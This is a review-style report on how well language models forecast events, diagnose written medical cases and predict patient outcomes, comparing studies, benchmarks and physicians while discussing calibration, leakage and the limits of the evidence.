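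In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using 5,120 questions that a program had written from news articles. Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind both studies, also trained another version of Qwen3-32B this way, called Foresight-32B, and tested it on questions that were still open. It reported the results in *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better).

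| Test | Before outcome training | After | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 1,265 past Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 past Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | Not reported |
| Foresight-32B, 251 live Polymarket questions | 0.253 | 0.199 | 0.170 |

The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven answers, but combining answers explains little of the gain. In the 2026 study, taking the median of seven answers from the untrained Qwen model lowered its Metaculus score only from 0.247 to 0.239.

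Before training on outcomes, the Qwen model did about as well as someone who always says 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, scored 0.205 in the same live test, according to Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B*. Foresight-32B's lead of 0.006 over o3 on 251 questions could easily be chance. Its improvement over the original Qwen model is much larger.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the model's score on past Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models tested. The scale gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to the right answer from about 65% to 69%.

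The trained model also made different mistakes from the general models. In the best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found, two came from the trained model. Most of the leading general models made similar predictions, perhaps because they learned from similar text, so averaging them helped less.

### Backtests and live results

Mantic says it achieved its success in live tournaments without outcome training, so that success is not evidence that such training helps. In the backtest, the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025 but the training questions ran to December, so the model could have learned about the test events from news supplied with later training questions. Turtel and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

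In Lightning Rod Labs' backtest, which simulated betting against Polymarket's prices, every model made money, including the ones without outcome training. The best returned about 12% on its stakes, mostly on questions priced between 40% and 60%. It would be surprising if ordinary models could beat a market so easily, and the company warns that subtle leakage in a backtest can distort comparisons with the market. In its later live test, which used a different betting rule, only Foresight-32B and o3 made a profit.

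The live test is therefore better evidence, though the company ran it and chose the questions itself, using published rules. The models could not see the market's prices. Foresight-32B closed about 65% of the gap between its starting model and the market.

Evidence from outside the company is more limited. Lightning Rod Labs' *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster* claims that a later version, Foresight V3, reached first place on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark run by University of Chicago researchers that gives every model the same information. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports that Foresight-32B was one of the rival systems that did not clearly beat the simple baseline in Murphy's backtest.

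Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports the company's newest results, a Brier score of 0.163 on questions that resolved in early 2026, compared with 0.178 for GPT-5.4. These results are also inconclusive because they come from another backtest and include no market price for comparison.

### What the training improves

Better calibration could account for most of the gain in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues. On the Metaculus questions, training reduced the average gap between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies from about 22 percentage points to 10. An average gap of 22 points means an average squared gap of at least 0.047, so correcting the untrained model's probabilities in hindsight would have lowered its Brier score by roughly that much, or about 70% of the 0.068 improvement.

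The most careful attempt to separate the causes is *AlphaBet*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive, read articles and then forecast. The outcome was the only feedback on what it chose to read. On test questions with several possible answers, the answer the model rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time after training, up from 41.6%. Calibration alone can't explain this, because making a model less confident does not change which answer it rates most likely.

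Ye and colleagues then gave both versions of the model the articles that each version had found. Their Brier score adds up the errors on all the possible answers, so it is generally higher than the scores above. A forecast that gave every answer the same probability would score 0.771.

| Who makes the forecast | With articles the untrained model found | With articles the trained model found | With no articles |
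|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the scores by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved them by about 0.06. Two other companies' models also forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, so its searches had become more useful in general.

With no articles, the untrained model did worse than an even spread of probability, and the trained model did about as well. The improvement looks more like reduced overconfidence than new knowledge of the world. But the trained model's advantage was larger when it had articles to read, which suggests it had also learned to weigh evidence better. Mantic's results fit this explanation, since its model gained seven points from training with research and forecasting tools and only three without them.

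Outcome training can also add unhelpful knowledge, because a model trained on the same question more than once can memorise what happened. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once to prevent this.

The trained GLM model still forecast much less accurately than the crowd. When the crowd gave the right answer a 60% chance, a forecaster who trailed the crowd by the model's average margin would have given it about 40%.

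### Does the skill carry over?

Calibration seems to transfer more readily than forecasting skill. Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, most of which had a name or place as the answer instead of yes or no. The model also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science unrelated to forecasting. Better calibration can help a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, even if it has gained no new knowledge.

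OpenForecaster also gave more consistent answers about events as far ahead as 2028, though consistency alone doesn't establish accuracy.

Its forecasting skill depended more on question format. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 of those to the training. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's training to GLM-4.5-Air, the model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. They suspect that training on preselected articles hurt the model, which made about a third fewer searches and other tool calls than before this training.

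Results also vary by subject. In the live test, Foresight-32B scored best of any model in five of eight categories, but o3 did better on politics and business, and some categories had few questions. Lightning Rod Labs also reports good results on company risks, regional economies and supply chains, but it trained a separate model for each subject. Those results therefore show that the method works in several fields, not that skill in one carries over to another. According to a survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, nobody has yet tested OpenForecaster's training in expert tournaments or with real money.

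### What human ratings do to calibration

Training on human ratings may instead make calibration worse. The best-known evidence is from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a multiple-choice exam, the pre-trained model's answers were right about as often as its probabilities implied, but the match was much worse after further training that included human ratings.

A likely reason is that raters prefer answers that sound sure. But the GPT-4 result is about the probabilities the model assigned internally to the exam's options, so it does not show how ratings affect a probability that a model writes down as a forecast.

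Experiments from 2025 suggest that human raters are not the only possible cause of overconfidence. OpenForecaster's calibration got worse when it was rewarded only for correct answers, without human raters. The common problem may be that neither human ratings nor a reward for correct answers alone depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A scoring rule does depend on this, which would explain why outcome training can improve calibration even in a model that has already had other kinds of reinforcement learning. None of these forecasting studies compared ratings with outcomes as rewards for the same model, so they can't show how much overconfidence comes from ratings.

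### Where there are too few outcomes

Training on real outcomes requires thousands of questions with known answers, and waiting for events to settle them is slow. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live questions as they resolve, and reports that its forecasts improved over eight days of training. This approach only works for events that resolve within days, so most developers use events that have already happened. Those events must be recent enough to be absent from the model's training text.

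This limits how far ahead the model can practise forecasting. If its training text ends a year ago, a developer today can fairly score forecasts of up to one year. For a newer model trained on more recent text, the old questions are useless and the period available for new ones is shorter. The questions in *Future-as-Label* covered events only days to several weeks ahead, so the training gave the model no direct practice at forecasting the next decade.

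Developers can get more training data from each event by asking about it on several dates. Ye and colleagues did this for 1,028 events as the news developed, which gave the model 3,965 forecasts to learn from. This worked better than using one date per event, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome was known. But forecasts about the same event all share one outcome, so adding dates is no substitute for adding events.

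Programs can also write large numbers of questions from the news, but the questions can be flawed. In Chandak and colleagues' first drafts, over 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. Turtel and colleagues discarded any question whose outcome a second model could not confidently determine. This filter is sensible, but it excludes the disputed and poorly recorded events that also give human experts the most trouble.

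Some fields have other sources of outcomes. Developers can train clinical models on hospital records, and a program can play thousands of games of Diplomacy against itself. Negotiation and social judgment have few comparable records.

Even where records exist, they can mislead a model as they mislead people. For example, a model trained on the records of Hogarth's personnel manager would have no outcomes for the applicants she rejected.

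## Do language models diagnose patients better than physicians?

The leading language models now diagnose written cases correctly more often than physicians given the same cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 83% of a set of very difficult cases, while general physicians with reference materials solved 36%. In a study of real emergency patients that the same journal published six months earlier, an older OpenAI model did better than two hospital physicians who read the same records.

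Neither system treated anyone. In other tests from 2025, models did worse than experienced physicians at weighing a single new fact, and many became much less accurate when researchers removed the familiar answer from a question.

### Why diagnosis is only partly wicked

Doctors can eventually settle many diagnoses with a biopsy, a scan or an operation, and journals publish the hardest cases with their solutions. But the first physician, like the emergency-room doctors in Hogarth's example, often never learns the answer. A patient sent home with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to another hospital. Physicians also order confirming tests mainly for diseases they already suspect, so a disease that nobody considered may never be recorded.

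Language models learn partly from case reports, which pair a patient's symptoms with a confirmed diagnosis. A model can train on far more of these reports than the number of rare-disease patients any physician will see. The reports should therefore make up for much of the missing feedback on diagnoses, at least for diseases that somebody eventually identified.

### Real emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with physicians on the records of 76 real emergency patients, randomly selected at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Two experienced specialists in internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the records as they stood at three points: on arrival (triage), after an emergency physician had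 seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When they were asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table gives the share of patients for whom a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
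|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model correctly diagnosed nine more of them than the better physician did, but by admission its lead had shrunk to two. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The model's lead was largest when there was little information, which is when wide knowledge of what could explain a few symptoms matters most.

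KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a patient in the test with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart.

The two physicians gave second opinions from records, so the experiment did not compare the model with the doctors who had examined the patients. Scoring the lists also took some judgment, and the two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time. Emergency physicians also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, which the experiment did not test. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. One of them, Adam Rodman, told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse with the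 records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

### What the other scores measured

The same study tested o1-preview, an early version of the model, on several sets of written cases. The physicians' scores came from earlier studies that used the same cases.

| Cases | What the score measured | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases | Perfect marks for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 (qualified), 16 of 72 (in training) |
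| 5 cases about what to do next | Points from a scheme agreed by 25 experts (median) | 89% | 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases | Points for diagnostic reasoning (median) | 97% | 74% |

The gaps in this table are widest on the measures where a model could most easily score well by fluent imitation. The first row measures how well a physician or model documents its reasoning. The second is scored against an answer key based on expert consensus, so a high score shows that the model recommends what experts would recommend.

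On the teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a physician has to consider immediately. o1-preview's typical list included 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the physicians' lists or those of GPT-4, an older model. o1-preview explained its reasoning far better than the physicians did, but it was not clearly safer. The cannot-miss comparison used only 18 responses from the model.

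A further test used 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and took the final diagnosis by the patient's own doctors as the correct answer. The model listed that diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" from the title.

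### One case, step by step

These tests give the model a case that somebody has already written up, but part of a physician's skill is deciding what to ask. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's work on health AI, said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned 304 of the journal's cases into a step-by-step test. A physician or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the participant asks for. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct.

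Microsoft's own entrant, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold in which one model plays a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the favourite, a fourth watches the cost and a fifth checks for mistakes. On 26 June 2025 the system tried a case that the journal had published that same day, so it could not have memorised the answer:

1. **The opening.** A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans had found thickened tissue in her abdomen and chest and around her heart.
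2. **Questions.** The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds. It learned that she was unusually thirsty and that the thickened tissue surrounded both kidneys and the aorta.
3. **First tests.** The panel put IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, at the top of its list. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues, came second, and lymphoma third. It chose a cheap blood test that could separate the first from the others, along with some routine blood tests.
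4. **Second tests.** The blood level of IgG4 was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top. The panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a gene mutation, and all three fitted.
5. **The diagnosis.** The panel answered Erdheim-Chester disease. The program asked whether it was sure, and it gave the same answer, which was correct.

The test also adds up what each investigation would cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test has a price from a large US health system. In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, treated the antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. This cost $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols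 confirmed the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

The Erdheim-Chester case also shows a weakness of the method. When a published case doesn't include a test result, the Gatekeeper makes one up, as it did here for the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays. It had access to the diagnosis, and its made-up results closely matched the textbook description. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found only eight possible problems and agreed that none revealed a diagnosis, and people and models used the same Gatekeeper. Even so, made-up results probably fit textbook descriptions better than real ones do, which would favour whoever knows the textbooks best.

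### How far ahead the models were

In the 2025 study, 21 general physicians from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases, spending about 12 minutes on each. The models' scores are for all 304 cases.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
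| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, textbooks or other doctors' advice, as they normally would, because the answers were online. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that, in the results from *Science*, physicians with reference materials solved 36% of the journal's cases, physicians without them solved 22%, and MAI-DxO, now running GPT-5, solved 83%. Smartmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* points out that the nearly fourfold advantage holds only against physicians without references. Against physicians with references, the system was a little more than twice as accurate.

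The new study also included 325 cases from emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. The system was right in 80% of them and the physicians in 47%.

Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the journal's cases without the panel. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost from $8,400 to around $5,400. It made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Weaker models gained much more from the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 46% to nearly 69%.

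It is harder to say how much of this skill came from imitation. GPT-4o learned mostly from text and human ratings, and it did better than the best physician in the 2025 study, who solved 41% of the cases. o3, which OpenAI trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap. MAI-DxO does not retrain the model, and neither Microsoft nor Brodeur and colleagues describe any training on what happened to patients.

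Nori and colleagues suggest that the models outperform physicians by combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This resembles the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues, where a model learned each subject from whoever knew it best. However, 17 of the 21 physicians worked in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. UA.News notes that the study did not include the experts and teams who usually handle such cases. The results therefore support the claim that these systems diagnose better than a generalist working alone. That comparison is still useful for patients who cannot reach a specialist.

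### Consultations with patient actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tao Tu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested Google's system AMIE in conversations with trained actors, who played patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and specialists preferred its performance on 30 of 32 criteria. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including several about empathy.

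The ratings are weaker evidence than the diagnoses. Specialists and actors can rate a thorough, polite answer highly even if it would not help a patient. Text chat also favors a language model, which can write long replies in seconds, over physicians, who rarely meet new patients that way. Actors also know their scripts, while real patients forget details, leave them out or describe them in confusing ways.

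AMIE's training relied heavily on simulated consultations. Models played both doctor and patient, another model criticised the doctor's performance, and AMIE then learned from the improved conversations. AMIE was largely imitating text that models had written and revised, with no real patients to show whether the advice was right.

### New facts and missing answers

A script concordance test measures how test-takers revise a judgment when they learn a new fact. For example, a physician who suspects a blood clot in the lungs learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. The physician then rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). If six of ten experts answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0, an answer of +1 earns full credit, +2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

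Liam McCoy and colleagues gave such tests to ten language models in 2025 and compared them with medical students, trainees and qualified physicians. The models did much worse than they do on multiple-choice exams. They did about as well as the students but worse than senior trainees and qualified physicians. They gave extreme ratings too often and seldom rated a fact as making no difference. The best model, o3, scored about 68%, while o1-preview scored about 58%, less than the older GPT-4o.

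The same o1-preview did very well on the written cases in Brodeur's study, so a model can apparently be good at naming a disease from a full description and worse at judging how much each fact should count. But a script concordance test scores answers by how well they agree with those of a panel of experts. If the experts react too little to new evidence, a model that reacts correctly loses marks. The result therefore shows that the models' answers differ from those of experienced physicians, but doesn't prove that the models are wrong about patients.

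Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested whether models depend on recognising a familiar answer. They took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was the right choice. A model that only matches symptoms to a familiar phrase may pick the closest remaining option instead.

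All six models were less accurate on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3 about 38. The altered questions may be harder, because ruling out every option takes more work than spotting the right one. Without physicians' scores on the same questions, it's hard to tell how much of the loss reflects poor reasoning.

The two models whose scores fell least when the questions were altered, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had both been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. That suggests later models would do better on altered questions. But reasoning training did not reliably help on the script concordance test. Developers have since replaced all the models in both experiments, so neither result measures what GPT-5 or its successors can do.

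### How serious the objections are

**Memorisation cannot explain a lead of this size.** The models may have seen some of the cases in training, which may have raised some scores. But Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the journal's cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those published after. The difference was not significant, though only 34 cases came after the cutoff, so the test could have missed a moderate effect of memorisation. The six diagnostic cases in the table have never been public. In Microsoft's 2025 study, the models did better on the newest 56 cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, than on the whole set.

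One objection to these comparisons is that somebody cleaned up the cases. The emergency records from Boston partly answer it, because nobody had tidied them for teaching. Microsoft's emergency cases answer it less completely. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that they include only admitted patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They leave out patients who went home, and physicians are least likely to hear about mistakes in diagnosing them.

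The recorded diagnoses used as the answer key also contain errors. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the other records are similar, nearly one in five contains an error. In those cases, a system could lose marks for a correct diagnosis or gain them by repeating the hospital's mistake.

Microsoft's set of published cases includes no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how often a system raises false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clinic patients have a serious disease. A system that catches eight of them and wrongly suspects the disease in 10% of the others will raise 107 alarms, of which 99 are false. A system could therefore score well on difficult cases and still lead to many needless tests in an ordinary clinic.

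**The models cannot examine anyone.** In most of these tests, physicians and models worked from the same text, which was fair in one sense but deprived physicians of information they are trained to use, such as how distressed a patient sounds. The models also depended on people for the information in that text. If a nurse writes that a patient looks grey and is breathing fast, a model that reads her note benefits from her judgment about what matters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if nobody skilled had seen the patient first.

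Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which patients will talk to the system while receiving their usual care. According to UA.News, the researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, which will show how often the two agree. The researchers will also have to find out what happened to the patients to learn which was right when they disagree.

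## Can language models predict how a patient will fare?

A language model given only a written description of a patient can predict death about as well as some established clinical scores. Statistical models trained on what happened to similar patients usually do better, and one language model trained on hospital outcomes has done better still. It is much less clear how any of them compare with physicians, because direct comparisons are hard to find for prognosis, though there are several for diagnosis.

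### How well physicians predict survival

In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont asked doctors how long each patient entering a hospice would live. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the median of the 468 estimates was 77 days, while the median survival was 24 days. *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* reports that only 20% of the study's estimates were within 33% of the actual survival time. A doctor who refers a patient to a hospice often loses track of the patient just before the outcome would show whether the estimate was right.

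Most later studies also found too much optimism. Among the studies in the systematic review, overestimates outnumber underestimates by thirteen to five.

*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports on 1,831 palliative patients. Doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and they were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting "months" would have been right 45% of the time. The teams were most reliable when they predicted "days", which was correct for 154 of 188 patients. Of their 697 errors, 503 were overestimates. When doctors gave more specific estimates on their own, only 32.3% were correct.

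The way the question is asked may affect how accurate a prognosis is. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long the best-off 10%, the middle and the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate, which matched the expected share.

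### Models that are only prompted

Dividing every hospice estimate by three would have removed most of the bias but would not have helped the doctors tell which patient would die first. Researchers call that ability discrimination and usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated.

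The table draws on three sources. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on predicting cancer survival. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes two studies of GPT-4 in intensive care. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained a model called NYUTron to predict hospital outcomes. Each row covers different patients, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

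| What the model predicted | Language model | AUC | Comparator | Comparator's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which prostate cancer patients die sooner | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.75* | Statistical model trained on similar patients | 0.82* |
| Death in hospital after cardiac arrest | GPT-4, prompted | 0.85 | Established clinical scores | Similar |
| Need for a breathing tube within 48 hours | GPT-4, prompted | 0.82 | Specialist physicians | Similar |
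| The same | GPT-4, prompted | 0.82 | Non-specialist physicians | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | NYUTron, trained on outcomes | 0.95 | Statistical model using standard risk factors | About 0.87 |
| Readmission within 30 days | NYUTron, trained on outcomes | 0.80 | Statistical model using standard risk factors | About 0.75 |

*These two scores are concordance indexes, which extend the AUC to survival times.

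The cancer study is the most recent and by far the largest test of a prompted model. A program turned each patient's age, cancer stage, mutations and treatment into a short paragraph. From this, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the patient's chance of being alive at six-month intervals over ten years, without seeing how any other patient had fared. Its developer had trained it to reason as well as to imitate text, so the results do not measure the effect of imitation alone. The study compared the model's estimates with those of a random survival forest, which combined many decision trees trained on patients from the same hospitals. The test covered about 5,000 patients in a group called MSK-CHORD and 18,000 from the Providence hospital network.

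On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of survival time were nearly as close as the forest's. For lung cancer in the MSK-CHORD group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was 2.35 years and the forest's was 2.16. But recorded survival in that group averaged 2.5 years, so both errors were large. Many patients were still alive, so Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had to estimate how long they would live. For prostate cancer in the same group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error was 5.52 years, smaller than the forest's 6.58. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both groups.

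A plausible explanation is that medical writing contains many survival averages for each type and stage of cancer, but far less about how one stage-four patient differs from another. In one experiment that fits this explanation, the model received only the stage and progression of the lung cancer, and its average error in the MSK-CHORD group rose by just 0.04 years.

Unlike hospice doctors, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to be too pessimistic, particularly over longer periods. The ten-year limit in the prompt may partly explain this. The model was usually poorly calibrated, but the paper is inconsistent about whether there were exceptions. Its results section reports that the model failed a calibration test for every cancer in both groups, while its discussion lists colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence as exceptions.

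Other comparisons with trained statistical models had similar results. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 prompted models on seven clinical prediction tasks. With one narrow exception, none beat conventional machine learning on any task.

Chung, Fong and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the notes of patients about to have surgery at three Seattle hospitals (*Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, 2024). They scored its yes-or-no predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that were right with the share of actual cases the model predicted. The best scores were 0.86 for death in hospital, 0.81 for admission to intensive care, 0.64 for admission to hospital and 0.61 for an unplanned admission.

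These scores look better than they are, because the researchers balanced their samples. If half the patients in a sample have the outcome, someone who predicts it for everybody gets an F1 score of 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's scores for hospital admission and unplanned admission. Chung and colleagues compared the model only with random guessing or, for durations, with always predicting the average. GPT-4 Turbo's best estimates of the length of a hospital stay were off by about 4.5 days, compared with 5.4 for that baseline. For time in the recovery room, the model did worse than the baseline.

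The score of 0.86 for deaths also depended on including other patients' notes and outcomes in the prompt. Without those examples, the model scored 0.74. Even a few dozen known outcomes therefore seem to have added something the model had not learned from text.

### Language models trained on hospital outcomes

NYUTron shows how imitation and outcomes can contribute to the same model. Jiang and colleagues trained it in two stages:

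1. **Imitation.** They hid 15% of the words in 7.25 million clinical notes from New York hospitals, and the model learned to fill them in. This taught it how clinicians write about patients.
2. **Outcomes.** They then trained it on notes labelled with what happened next, such as whether the patient returned within 30 days.

NYUTron is tiny by 2026 standards, with 109 million parameters, and it outputs a risk estimate instead of text. The statistical models in the table also learned from outcomes, but they used a short list of facts about each patient, such as age, heart rate or previous emergency visits. So NYUTron's advantage probably came from information in the notes that those lists left out.

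Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the first stage of training helped. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled examples to reach an AUC of 0.75 on readmission, while a version that skipped the first stage needed about 100,000. But NYUTron still had to learn from labelled outcomes, and with 1,000 examples or fewer it did no better than the conventional model. A first stage that used web pages and books instead of clinical notes helped little.

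From January to April 2022, NYUTron read discharge notes as doctors signed them, without influencing anyone's care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission within 30 days, and the model had flagged 82% of those. But only about one in five of the discharges it flagged led to a readmission, which implies that it flagged about 13,000, or 45% of the total. That is a lot of patients for a hospital to follow up. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had flagged and judged 27 preventable.

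Jiang and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated overall once they had rescaled its probabilities. Its discrimination varied between departments, from an AUC of 0.90 in neurology to 0.68 in general internal medicine. When they retrained it on more than 42,000 intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, it reached only 0.67, though it still did better than a similar model whose earlier training had included notes from that hospital.

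Later work supports the idea that clinical notes contain useful evidence. Danford (2025), in *AI models improve prediction of surgical complications using preoperative clinical notes*, describes a study of nearly 85,000 notes from a St Louis hospital. Language models trained on the notes predicted complications better than an older method of turning words into numbers. In *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025), a statistical model predicted deaths more accurately when information GPT had extracted from discharge notes was added to the other records. Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease divided the work in a similar way, with physicians describing the biopsies and a formula weighting their descriptions.

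### The missing comparison with physicians

Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with six physicians, but on only 20 patients. The model identified nine of the 11 who returned to hospital, while the median physician identified half, and their false alarm rates were the same. A difference of three or four patients is weak evidence that the model predicts better than physicians.

The breathing-tube study in the table is more informative because its researchers followed patients forward in time at several hospitals. It suggests a prompted model can match specialists on a narrow question about the next two days.

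*Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* compared GPT-4 with six clinicians at judging whether people starting online therapy had suicidal thoughts with a plan. GPT-4 was right in 91% of the cases that all six clinicians judged correctly, and in 72% of the larger set that at least one judged correctly. GPT-4 may have picked up the clinicians' way of judging, or some cases may be easier for everyone. The task was to detect plans that patients already had at intake, so it was closer to diagnosis than to prognosis.

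Researchers more often compare language models with other models than with physicians. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two language models with a neural network at predicting deaths after a heart attack. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a model trained on outcomes at predicting deaths after a brain haemorrhage. Such studies are easier to run because hospital records contain outcomes but seldom a physician's numerical forecast. Still, researchers could ask physicians to make predictions from the records of several hundred past patients, as Jiang and colleagues did with 20.

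### Probabilities before and after a test

Prognosis also requires revising a probability when new information arrives, a smaller skill for which there is better evidence. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 practitioners, mostly physicians, about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test for it detects every case (100% sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy people (95% specificity). The practitioners had to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease.

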